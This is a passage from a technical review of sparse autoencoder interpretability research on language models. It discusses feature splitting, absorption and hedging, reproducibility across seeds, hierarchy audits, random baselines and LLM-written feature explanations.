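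To test the second prediction, the team trained dictionaries of 16,384 features on five mixtures of data, including one with only datasets built from Wikipedia and one with only other datasets. Between 26% and 59% of the features had a match in a dictionary trained on another mixture. For comparison, at most 15% of the directions found by principal component analysis (PCA) had a match, with a median of 1%. PCA finds the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most.

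PCA is a weak baseline here because its directions depend heavily on the distribution of the data. Also, only two of the ten possible pairs of mixtures had no datasets in common, so the 26–59% range mostly describes dictionaries trained on some of the same text.

For the third prediction, the team used categories with known hierarchies: the first letters of words, the countries and continents of cities, and the biological classification of species. For each category, they picked the SAE feature that detected it best on half the data, then scored that feature on the other half. At every level of each hierarchy, the average score was highest for dictionaries of 65,536 or 131,072 features. No dictionary reliably detected the continent from a city's name alone, so the team embedded questions such as "what continent is [city] in".

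The clearest example of a lost feature returning is the one for words starting with "a". With 512 features, the best detector for these words fired on 96% of those beginning with "ab". With 2,048 features, the figure fell to 24% because narrower features had taken over many of those words. With 131,072 features, it rose to 95%.

But the dip disappeared when the smaller dictionaries were allowed 128 active features. This suggests that the general feature was lost mainly because the limit on active features was too low, and that a larger dictionary may not be the only way to get it back.

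All of these tests use a single summary of each text. Peng and colleagues suggest the token-by-token activations used in most SAE work as a natural next test.

### Molecules

Peng and colleagues explain feature splitting with molecules, their term for SAE directions that combine several atoms. Suppose there is one atom each for pets, cats and dogs, and every text about a cat or a dog also activates the pet atom. A dictionary with one feature learns a mixture that is mostly "pet" with a little "cat" and "dog", and this feature fires on texts about either animal. A dictionary with two features learns "pet + cat" and "pet + dog", so neither feature fires on all pets. A dictionary with three features can learn the atoms separately, which brings back the general pet feature.

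If "pet" and "dog" always have strength 1, the two compounds already rebuild every activation exactly, with one active feature instead of two, so adding a third feature doesn't help. As with the blue square, separating the atoms is useful only if their strengths vary.

To look for molecules in real dictionaries, the team used the 131,072 features of the largest Gemini SAE as stand-ins for atoms and wrote directions from smaller dictionaries as combinations of them. In the dictionary of 2,048 features, the direction for words starting with "ab" was roughly

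$$0.85\,a_{\text{ab}} + 0.36\,a_{\text{a}}$$

The features for "ap" and "as" had the same structure, with coefficients of 0.84 and 0.79 on the specific prefix and about 0.35 on "a", so these narrower features still contained the general "a" direction.

A second mixed feature, from the dictionary of 4,096 features, fired on several meanings of "transform". The team added stand-in atoms one at a time and needed 17 to bring the squared error below 5%. The largest was a feature for the word "transform" (0.68), followed by features for the Transformers film and toy franchise (0.20), the idea of change (0.17) and electrical transformers (0.16). A question about whether Autobots are stronger than Decepticons activated both the mixed feature and the franchise feature.

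This is a much closer fit than the meta-SAE's 55%. Some of the improvement comes from having 131,072 candidates to choose from, but 17 directions chosen from that many random ones would account for only about a tenth of a direction in 3,072 dimensions. So the mixed feature clearly shares structure with the larger dictionary. The team reports only a few of these decompositions, as illustrations.

The meta-SAE explained a large dictionary with a small set of general directions, while Peng and colleagues explain small dictionaries with directions from the largest one. They acknowledge that they have no guarantee these directions are atoms. They say M is probably very large, so a dictionary of 131,072 features should contain molecules too. At that size, the prefix features decompose into single atoms by construction, because they are the same features that the experiment uses as atoms.

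Some independent evidence suggests that the larger dictionary is cleaner. Among the features for "a" and two-letter prefixes beginning with "a", the median cosine similarity fell from 0.144 at 32,768 features to 0.008 at 131,072. But the limit on active features also doubled between those sizes, so dictionary size may not explain the whole drop.

Molecules also make the 70% figure harder to interpret. If the stand-ins for "ab" and "a" are nearly perpendicular, as most of these prefix directions are, then the "ab" molecule has a similarity of about 0.85 to the "ab" stand-in. It passes the 0.7 threshold even though it contains the parent direction. A match in every larger dictionary is therefore weak evidence that a feature is atomic.

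A deeper problem concerns general concepts and their narrower versions. The uniqueness theorem doesn't apply when one feature always brings another with it, as "dog" brings "pet". The team proves a separate recovery theorem for this case, but it covers only when each feature fires. The directions are not unique, as a text with one unit of each atom shows:

$$a_{\text{pet}} + a_{\text{dog}} = 2\,a_{\text{pet}} + (a_{\text{dog}} - a_{\text{pet}})$$

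Both sides use two features, which fire on the same texts, but the second feature points in a different direction on each side. The same applies to Einstein and "scientist". Even if the theory is correct, it doesn't determine how much of the scientist direction belongs in the Einstein direction, which the meta-SAE was meant to measure.

### Different seeds, different features

The most direct challenge to a fixed set comes from changing only the random seed, which sets an SAE's starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose of EleutherAI trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. For SAEs with 131,072 features trained on a layer of Llama 3 8B, only 30% of features appeared in both. For SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia 160M, a much smaller model, 42% did. Paulo and Belrose's test was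 stricter than Peng and colleagues' because it required both the encoder and decoder weights to match.

The problem remained when Paulo and Belrose compared more seeds. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these features were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest counterpart in another run responded to characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE offers a useful way to divide up activation space, not a list of the features the model truly uses.

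Peng and colleagues found the same effect. When they retrained Gemini SAEs with a new seed, 91.8% of features had a match in SAEs with 512 features, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768. Although the percentage fell, the number of matched features rose from 470 to 17,856. Their explanation is that all the runs recover the common atoms but use the remaining features differently.

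This reply reconciles the theory with seed dependence but makes the theory hard to refute. The recovery principle guarantees only a shrinking fraction of the features as the dictionary grows, so a falling percentage of shared features is not evidence for or against it. How often the shared features fire is more informative, but that evidence is mixed. Paulo and Belrose found that the most frequent features tended to appear in every run and the rarest in only one, but a significant number of the unshared features fired more often than features that all nine runs had found.

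In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how reliably features reappear across training runs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and checked how often each feature of one SAE had a close match in the others. About 52% of the features were stable, meaning they reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% were unstable, meaning they reappeared in at most 5%.

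Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features fire less often. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. When the team trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, almost none of the features were stable, although automatic interpretation could still give these SAEs' features high scores. Stability is therefore better evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned than a plausible description is.

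These results fit a theory in which every run finds a common core. But more training did not remove the unstable group, which levelled off at about 8% after ten billion tokens. Allowing more active features enlarged the group, from 5% of features with 32 active to 12% with 80. Peng and colleagues recommend raising the limit on active features as dictionaries grow, so that molecules separate. The two findings come from different kinds of models, but they suggest that raising the limit may make features less reproducible.

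Although the directions of the unstable features differed between runs, they lay in much the same region of activation space, so they were not random noise. That region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features occupied. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial 32-dimensional data with 80 features in general positions and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but features from the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

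In that experiment the 20 features exist, but SAEs can't reliably find them. The postulate rules out this case. Any three directions in a plane can be combined to cancel out, so a plane can't hold 20 atoms under the condition on combinations of 2K directions.

### Features that need more than one direction

Many directions in one plane could also come from a single two-dimensional feature, such as the circle formed by the days of the week. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) models activations as sums of features that each occupy a subspace of one or more dimensions.

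Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, showed how such features can force an SAE to split them. Suppose a feature's values lie on a circle and the SAE may use only one direction for each value. Strengths can't be negative, so the directions have to be spread around the whole circle. Keeping the error below 10% of the radius takes 32 evenly spaced directions, and keeping it below 1% takes 315. If two directions may be active at once, four directions (up, down, left and right) are enough to rebuild every point exactly.

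For a feature with D dimensions and at most k active directions, where k is smaller than D, the number of directions needed grows at least in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{t}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(D-k)/k}$$

Here t is the length of the activation and ε is the largest allowed error. For a four-dimensional feature with one active direction, cutting the allowed error tenfold multiplies the minimum by a thousand. Once k reaches D, the D directions can rebuild the feature, so the problem disappears.

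The pair also proved that the older penalty on the sum of feature strengths encourages splitting even when there are enough active directions, because adding an in-between direction lowers the penalized loss, as in the "blue square" example. This second result doesn't apply to TopK SAEs, which Peng and colleagues used.

In TopK SAEs, the limit on active features can still cause splitting. Dalili and Mahdavi planted 16-dimensional features in artificial data and counted how many SAE features accounted for 90% of the representation of one of them. The count rose from about 32 to 647 when they reduced the number of active features from 64 to 32. For four-dimensional features, it stayed near 8. Peng and colleagues traced the missing "a" feature to a similarly strict limit, so the two accounts agree on one cause of splitting.

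They disagree about what the SAE should find. In Dalili and Mahdavi's design, each unit is a group of directions that switches on as a whole. On GPT-2, the group that best detected a family of concepts, such as weekdays, also indicated the correct member 86% of the time. The best ordinary SAE reached 69% with the same number of directions. The grouped SAE was slightly worse at rebuilding activations, and its units were harder to describe, with an automatic interpretation score of 83% compared with 86–88%.

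Groups don't always keep a feature whole either. *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers* (2026) tested a similar design on artificial curved shapes, such as helices and rolled-up sheets. Some shapes still split, almost always between two groups that covered nearly perpendicular parts. Increasing the number of groups from 128 to 512 did not prevent this.

Peng and colleagues reply that curved shapes are compatible with atoms. They recorded how strongly twelve month-related features of their largest Gemini SAE fired on the name of each of the 366 days of the year. Without the features' directions, these strengths reproduced the curved arrangement of dates in the original embeddings. Eight colour features did the same for 374 colours. The team selected the features by inspecting the data. The results show that a few separate features can carry the information in a curve.

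*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes SAE features as tiles, each responding to one stretch of a continuous shape and overlapping with its neighbours. To represent years, most of the SAEs it examined learned some features that track the last digit, firing every ten years, and others that carry information about the decade. Tiling would also produce twelve month features on a ring of dates, so finding them doesn't show that the separate features are more basic than the ring.

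The directions that Peng and colleagues set aside could help distinguish the two accounts. If the months are atoms, their twelve directions should be clearly independent. If they are tiles on a circle, the directions should lie close to a single plane, and the postulate would not hold for them.

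## Audits of learned features and their hierarchies

In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a feature for words starting with "a" stopped firing on most words starting with "ab" as the dictionary grew. Failures like this are easy to spot because spelling is easy to check. Since 2024, several teams have deliberately looked for them. Some compare learned features with a known answer or with random directions. Others specify what a sensible hierarchy of features should do, then check whether the learned features do it.

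### Feature absorption

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the problem and measured it, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. They asked the model for the first letter of a word and recorded its activations on that word. They then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to identify the letter from the activations. For each letter, they also found the SAE feature whose encoder weights were closest in direction to the probe. They used Google's published SAEs, which had about 16,000 or 65,000 features. None of these SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

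One SAE had a feature that fired on most words starting with S, but on "short" a feature for that word fired instead. The decoder direction of the "short" feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main feature's. But the "short" feature fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the activation.

The team then switched off features one at a time and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to the other letters. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. When they first removed that feature's component along the probe, switching off what remained of it had no significant effect. The model therefore relied on the "short" feature for the spelling.

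This happens because of the sparsity penalty. As in the "blue square" example, one feature that combines "starts with S" with whatever else distinguishes "short" reconstructs the activation at a lower penalty than two separate features. The general "starts with S" feature still works as before on every other S word. Combining the two loses nothing, because "short" always starts with S, and it doesn't require an extra feature in the dictionary.

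Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four planted features, one common and three rare. When all four occurred independently, the SAE recovered each of them. When one of the rare features could occur only together with the common one, the SAE's common feature stopped activating in exactly the cases where that rare feature occurred, and the SAE's direction for the rare feature became a mixture of both. The other two features were unaffected.

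To count such cases in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which the letter's own features did not activate. They counted a case as absorption if switching off one feature hurt the spelling much more than switching off any other, and that feature's direction overlapped with the probe's. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including their own for two other small language models. Larger dictionaries and stricter sparsity made it more common.

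The count is probably too low, since it misses cases where several features share the absorbed role or where the general feature fires weakly. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then the model has copied the letter information to a later token. It also requires a property whose correct value is known for every input. Nobody has that information for deception, where a feature that fails to fire on some relevant inputs would matter most.

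Absorption may explain an oddity in the Einstein feature, whose parts included a base feature for words starting with a capital E. If the Einstein feature had absorbed a general capital E feature, the meta-SAE would find a capital E part in it.

### Feature hedging

Absorption gets worse in larger dictionaries, but smaller ones have a different problem. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) showed in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has no room for a concept, its other features take on part of that concept.

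Suppose a dictionary has room for one feature, and five texts are about animals, one of them about a dog. The directions for "animal" and "dog" are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has strength 1 in the texts where it appears. If the feature points exactly along "animal", it rebuilds four texts perfectly and misses the dog part of the fifth, for a total squared error of 1. If it tilts until it contains about a quarter as much "dog" as "animal", the total error falls to 0.76. Every text now has some error, but the total is lower because squaring makes one large mistake count for more than several small ones. An SAE trained on data with the same proportions learned roughly this mixture.

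When two concepts tended to avoid each other, the learned direction instead contained a negative amount of the missing one. The two failures differ in most respects:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | sparsity | reconstruction error |
| Condition | a narrow concept that always brings a general one with it | any correlation between concepts |
| Narrow concept | has its own feature | has no feature |
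| Effect on the general feature | stops firing in some cases, while its direction stays the same | mixes in another concept, both in its direction and in when it fires |
| Gets worse with | larger dictionaries | smaller dictionaries |

To measure hedging in real SAEs, Chanin and colleagues added 64 new features to a trained SAE and continued training it alongside an unextended copy. If the old features had contained parts of the new concepts, they should lose those parts as the new features learn them. The team measured how far the old decoder directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. In SAEs with 128 to 65,536 features for Gemma 2 2B, hedging was worst at 4,096 features and below, and never reached zero.

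In one case, a newly added feature fired on code that loads style sheets into web pages. The old feature that lost the most in the new feature's direction tracked "rel", an HTML attribute used to link style sheets. Hedging may also affect meta-SAEs, since a dictionary of 2,304 base features is small, but the team tested only SAEs trained on activations.

### Nested dictionaries as a remedy

Bussmann and colleagues designed the Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, to prevent absorption. They put the features in a fixed order and train several dictionaries at once, each consisting of the first m features:

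$$L = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

Here x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features alone, 𝓜 is the list of dictionary sizes, and the last term helps keep features from dying. A small SAE for a model trained on children's stories had a feature for female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In a larger ordinary SAE, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily" because a separate feature for that name fired instead. In a Matryoshka SAE, the inner dictionary has to reconstruct "Lily" without the outer ones, so the loss would rise if the female feature didn't fire on "Lily".

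On artificial data with a planted tree of concepts, an ordinary SAE's general features did not fire when a narrower feature did, while the Matryoshka SAE's general features still fired. On Gemma 2 2B, Matryoshka SAEs had much less absorption and did better at classifying and erasing concepts, but their reconstruction was slightly worse.

But the inner dictionaries are small, so they suffer from hedging. Chanin and colleagues noticed that hedging makes the general feature respond more to the narrow concept, while absorption makes it respond less. They therefore gave the inner dictionaries less weight in the loss, so that the errors would partly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, giving each dictionary about three-quarters of the weight of the next larger one beat both ordinary and standard Matryoshka SAEs on three measures. Results on a fourth measure, spurious correlation removal, were better with higher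 weights. The team could not explain why this differed from the result for targeted probe perturbation, one of the first three measures, since the two should agree.

Later work suggests that two measures of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), targeted probe perturbation and spurious correlation removal, are unreliable. Targeted probe perturbation switches off the features most associated with a concept, then checks whether a classifier for that concept gets worse while classifiers for related concepts don't. Spurious correlation removal starts with a classifier trained on biased data, such as data in which all the doctors are male, then switches off the features most associated with the misleading attribute and measures how much of the bias disappears. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) tested snapshots of SAEs taken during training and found that, with 500 features switched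 off, both scores fell as training went on. On artificial data with 16,384 known features, spurious correlation removal at high settings gave better scores to worse SAEs.

Chanin also compared four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in their number of nested levels, training each design three times. The differences between designs clearly exceeded chance variation on only seven of 34 measures, four of which measured reconstruction. On several other measures, the best design was different in each run. Small reported gains of one SAE design over a similar one are therefore weak evidence that it is better, and this applies to some of the evidence for reweighting.

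### Do the features form a hierarchy?

A general feature without holes must also relate correctly to the narrower ones. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for a parent feature and its children. Each child should be more specific than its parent, and the children should resemble one another. When a child fires, the parent should fire too, usually at least as strongly, and their strengths should rise and fall together. When the parent fires, a child should often fire too, since an image with a bird usually shows a particular kind of bird.

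They tested six types of SAE on image representations from three models, CLIP, DINOv2 and Gemma 4 E2B. Most of the SAEs have no explicit hierarchy, so they built one by linking two features if one fired on a large enough share of the images that activated the other. They used 500,000 images to build the hierarchies and another 500,000 to score them. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP.

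| SAE type | Features in the hierarchy | Number of levels | Features at level three or deeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE, with fixed groups of features | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionary sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested limits on active features | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE, with a built-in hierarchy | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

The sixth type produced no hierarchy on CLIP, because its training discourages similar features from firing together. The ordinary SAE did well on meaning, as its child features were mostly more specific than their parents and similar to their siblings. It did less well on when and how strongly the features fired. Even when a parent and child fired together, the parent tended to fire more weakly when the child fired more strongly, a pattern that Grandien and colleagues call soft absorption. Matryoshka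 SAEs reduced ordinary absorption but still showed soft absorption.

Building in a hierarchy did not help. In the H-SAE, parents and children fired together as designed, but its features were about as coherent as random groupings of images, and almost none of the children were more specific than their parents. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionary sizes, the design Bussmann and colleagues tested, also scored close to random on specificity. That result is for images, so it doesn't contradict their findings on text, but it shows that reducing absorption doesn't guarantee a meaningful hierarchy.

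The best design produced some sensible trees. One placed chickens under birds, and roosters, hens and eggs under chickens, though it also placed angels under birds. Another tree grouped swimming pools with fishing ponds and billiards. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so the word "pool" probably caused this grouping. The SAE may have described CLIP correctly, even though a person would call the category a mistake.

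This audit can miss the absorption that the spelling test detects. If a parent feature stops firing whenever a certain child fires, the audit never links the two and leaves the pair out of its scores. The specificity measure also depends on the image encoder's similarity scores, although the team checked the measure against ImageNet's category hierarchy.

### Planted features

Nobody has a full list of the correct features in a real model, so some audits use artificial data with planted features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each sparse autoencoder (SAE) exactly 3,200 features and the correct level of sparsity, so that neither setting would keep it from finding the planted directions.

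When all the planted features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, for example, found three out of 3,200. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some planted features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four types explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features, and the other three found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. That pattern fits the recovery principle of Peng and colleagues, whose experiments also used TopK SAEs.

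In a space this crowded, many different sets of 20 directions can approximate the same activation, so good reconstruction is weak evidence that the directions are the right ones. Planting known features in artificial data is the only direct test, but its results apply to real models only if the data resemble real activations. Here the planted features occurred independently, which ruled out absorption because it requires one concept to imply another. TopK's advantage also didn't carry over to real activations, where partly random versions of it stayed competitive with the trained one.

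### Random baselines

A random baseline tests a measure by applying it to features that should fail. Korznikov and colleagues applied several measures to their partly random SAEs. The table shows the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, about 160 of them active per token, trained on Gemma 2 2B.

| SAE | Variance explained | Classification with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
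| Fully trained | 85.2% | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder directions kept near random starting values | 78.5% | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder directions fixed at random values | 57.0% | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder weights fixed at random values | 47.5% | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Guessing would score 0.5 on classification. The editing test copies feature values from one token to another, for example from "Tokyo" to "Paris", and checks that the model's answer for Paris's country changes to Japan while its answer for the language stays French. A trained mask determines which values are copied. With so many features available, training can probably find a combination that works even if the individual directions mean little. Bussmann and colleagues also found their Tokyo edits by searching through combinations of parts, so a random baseline would help to judge those edits.

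The team's claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong, because no single baseline matches them on every measure. Across two models and several layers, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. With a random encoder, about 30% of features had descriptions that scored above 0.7 on automatic interpretation, whereas the trained SAE's average score was 0.90.

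The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds, because its directions only had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting values. Such a direction can still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a meaningful direction perpendicular to its start. Under a stricter limit of 0.95, which lowers that maximum to 0.31, the SAE still scored 0.637 on classification and 0.681 on editing. The critique therefore mostly holds, and the team directs it at the measures, not at SAEs as such.

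When a trained SAE scores no better than a random one, the measure gives no evidence that training found anything, though the features may still be good. Beating the random baseline is only a minimum requirement, because a dictionary full of absorbed or compound features could also do it. Gerasimov and colleagues measured whether features reappear across training runs, which separates learned from random structure more clearly.

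### Problems in the strongest features

Most scores average all features equally, although a few features account for much of the activity. Zhang and Wang (2026) argue in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* that this hides the worst problems. They derive five criteria from the purpose of an SAE, which is to provide atomic interpretable units, the basic items used to explain the model. Each feature should stand for one concept, no two features should stand for the same concept, the dictionary should cover all the concepts, every feature should be used, and only a few should be active at once.

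They measure a feature's dominance as its share of all the activity on an input:

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently firing features account for 7.8% of the activity, out of thousands of features.

To test whether a feature stands for one concept, Zhang and Wang use automatic interpretation with a ranking task. A judge sees three new examples that activate the feature weakly, moderately and strongly, and has to rank them using only the feature's description. Guessing would give the right order one time in six. Simpler yes-or-no tests check only whether the feature fires. For 80 artificial features, Zhang and Wang wrote false descriptions that were right about when the feature fired but swapped its strong and moderate cases. The true description scored higher than the false one for all 80 features on the ranking test, but for at most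 22 on the yes-or-no tests.

Over more than 600 SAEs, the most dominant quarter of features scored 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap was small but appeared in 65% of the SAEs. It was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1), and also appeared for Matryoshka SAEs (4.0). Gated and JumpReLU SAEs showed no significant gap, possibly because their settings allowed more active features. On artificial data, where the concepts are known and no judge is needed, dominant features were again less likely to fire within a single concept.

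A test on held-out examples measures how well a description predicts when and how strongly a feature fires, but it can easily miss an exception. Suppose a feature fires on words starting with S, except for "short". If "short" is one of thousands of such words, few samples will include it, and the description "words starting with S" will score well.

Dominant features also overlapped more. Zhang and Wang counted two features as redundant if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity above 0.7. In the median SAE, the most dominant quarter of features had 1.64 times its expected share of such overlaps. They attribute part of this to feature sharding, in which several features write nearly the same direction but fire in different contexts. In an SAE for the small model Pythia 160M, one feature fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity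 of 0.74, but the features fired 316 and 57 times and only seven times together. Adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its predictions.

Sharding differs from absorption, where the general feature remains but fails to fire on some cases it should cover. Still, it is hard to call these two features duplicates. A similarity of 0.74 corresponds to an angle of about 42 degrees, so their directions differ substantially. Both features concern words that introduce a noun, and the overlap could be a shared parent concept, which is how Peng and colleagues would explain it.

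Overlap alone also doesn't show that features interfere. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, multiply the overlap between two directions by how strongly the features are active together:

$$I_{ij} = (d_i \cdot d_j)\; \mathbb{E}[z_i z_j]$$

The second factor is the product of the two strengths z, averaged over all inputs. It is zero for features that never fire together, however similar their directions. By this measure, the pair in Pythia hardly interacts, while two features that overlap modestly but are constantly active together may interact strongly.

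### Interventions across contexts

Of these checks, only intervening on a feature can show that the model responds to it. In the "short" example, the intervention showed that the missing letter had moved to another feature, but only for one word and one task. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, asked whether removing the same feature has the same effect everywhere.

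They used three SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, each with about 65,000 features. For every context in which a feature was active, they rebuilt the activation with and without that feature, ran the rest of the model on both versions, and recorded how the scores of all possible next words changed. Using the SAE's reconstruction in both cases kept its ordinary errors out of the comparison. If a feature stood for one fixed thing, the changes should point in roughly the same direction each time.

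This was rare in all three SAEs. Features linked to facts, such as which country a city is in, had fairly orderly effects, but these usually spread over several directions. Features linked to operations, such as copying a word from earlier in the text, had scattered effects, as expected, since the word to copy keeps changing. Hoang and colleagues conclude that a feature can be interpretable and play an important role in the model without providing a reliable direction for steering.

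The same caution applies to steering with the parts of a feature. Shafran and colleagues tested steering with their shared and private neurons for the days of the week on only one prompt, "I think that". The effects matched the names of the parts, but showing that they do so in general would require tests on other prompts.

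## Asking a language model for the parts of a feature

Some researchers ask a language model to describe the parts of a feature, then test whether the descriptions are right. Other methods split the feature mathematically first and name the parts afterwards.

### Five parts and fifteen sentences

*Exploring Decomposability of SAE Features*, a forum post inspired by the meta-SAE, tried this on Gemma Scope, Google's public collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 models. It took a random sample of features from layer 20 of the 2B model. These features already had short automatic labels on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features. For each feature, ChatGPT named five parts and wrote three sentences meant to express each one. If "physicist" is a part of an Einstein feature, one sentence might describe someone doing experiments on optics and gravity. The post then measured how strongly the original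 feature fired on all 15 sentences.

About 35% of the features decomposed cleanly, meaning they fired on the sentences for all the parts. Others fired mainly on the sentences for some of the parts, so they were narrower than their labels. Around a third never fired. The author gives no sample size and acknowledges the method needs testing on more features.

The label of feature 6772 describes terms related to Denmark's history and politics, but the feature fired mostly on sentences about war, especially the German occupation during the Second World War. Many of its strongest examples on Neuronpedia also concern war and occupation, so the label was probably too broad. Splitting the label into parts revealed the mismatch because the test sentences covered several aspects of Danish history, and only some of them activated the feature. The narrower concept may also have parts. Sentences about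 the occupation of Norway would show whether the feature requires Denmark at all.

The clean cases are hard to interpret. Suppose an Einstein feature's direction is an equal mixture of five perpendicular parts, and text about Einstein contains each part at strength 1. The dot product between the activation and the feature's direction is then √5 (about 2.24). A sentence that contains only "physicist" gives 1/√5 (about 0.45), which is a fifth as much and may fall below the feature's threshold. A feature made of these parts could therefore fail the test. A broad feature for pets would pass easily, because it fires on cats, dogs and hamsters. The 35% is better evidence that some labels cover several subtopics than that the features' directions are combinations of simpler ones.

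The author also reports no control sentences on unrelated topics, which would have shown how often a feature fires by accident.

### Why a feature stays silent

The author attributes much of the features' failure to fire to ChatGPT's sentences. Some features fire on particular characters, such as curly braces, and ChatGPT wrote sentences describing curly braces without including any. Better prompting might fix this quickly. Feature 2779 is more puzzling because its label refers to statistical terms in research studies, but it did not fire on regressions, correlations or p-values, and the examples that activate it most strongly look unrelated to the label.

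Labels on Neuronpedia are often poor guides to what activates a feature. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested labels by having a language model write text from each one and checking whether the text activated the feature. Across two layers in each of three models, the default labels, written by GPT-4o-mini, passed 16–38% of the time. Labels by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better, at 19–56%.

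One feature in Gemma 2 9B responds to the programming language Dart, but its label described coding syntax and web development. A sentence about an HTML template, written from that label, did not activate the feature. An explainer model that He and colleagues trained with feedback from real activations identified Dart, and a sentence based on that model's description activated the feature more strongly than any example on record.

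The feature can also be at fault, as in absorption. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without labels. They gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 snippets that activate a feature and asked it for ten new, similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new snippets that activate it.

In a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, 1,347 of the features tested had descriptions that scored at least 0.9 on automatic interpretation. Of these, 82 fired on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were suitable, people rated 62 texts from the study on which well-described features did not fire. They judged 79% of these texts indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of genuine activating texts.

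So the feature itself is sometimes the reason it doesn't fire. But only about 6% of the well-described features had a sensitivity of half or less, and Tian and colleagues had excluded features that were rare or that stopped firing when their examples were shortened. When a feature doesn't fire on any of 15 sentences, a wrong label or badly chosen sentences seem more likely to be the cause. In early trials, Tian and colleagues also noticed that adding automatic descriptions to the prompt made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which they attribute to the descriptions being too general. The forum experiment might therefore have had fewer features that didn't fire if ChatGPT had worked from activating examples.

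### Components and near-miss sentences

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, addressed two faults in automatic descriptions, which are often too broad and assume that a feature has only one meaning. They wrote each explanation as a set of components, which suits a feature such as the one Peng and colleagues found for "transform", which also fired on the toy franchise and on electrical equipment. Any one of these components may activate the feature, whereas Einstein's parts are supposed to be present together.

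The explanations are also revised repeatedly. In a tree-based method, one explanation can branch into several revised versions, so an early mistake in the wording doesn't have to remain in the final explanation.

To test the results, the team looked for close negatives, sentences that resemble the activating ones but do not activate the feature. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". Suppose a judge has the description "the word stop" and has to sort ten activating sentences from ten others. If the others are random, few will contain "stop", and the judge will score close to 100%. If they are sentences like "the bus stop was empty", the judge will accept all 20 and score 50%, the same as guessing, which shows that the description is too broad.

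Ma and colleagues report that both the component format and the tree-based method improved the explanations. The close negatives revealed biases in existing interpretability methods that did not show up in less demanding tests.

In *SAGE*, Han, Xu and colleagues (2025) pursued a similar idea with an automated loop of experiments. GPT-5 reads ten passages that strongly activate a feature and proposes four explanations. For each one, it writes a test sentence, measures the feature's response, and accepts, rejects or revises the explanation, or tries another sentence. If several unrelated explanations remain, the final description includes them all.

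One feature in the model Qwen3-4B had the label "English negative contractions". Test sentences with "won't" and "don't" did not activate it, and the loop narrowed the description to the ending of "can't". A feature in Gemma 2 2B fired on programming constructs called locks, which stop parts of a program from interfering with one another, but not on a sentence about a door lock.

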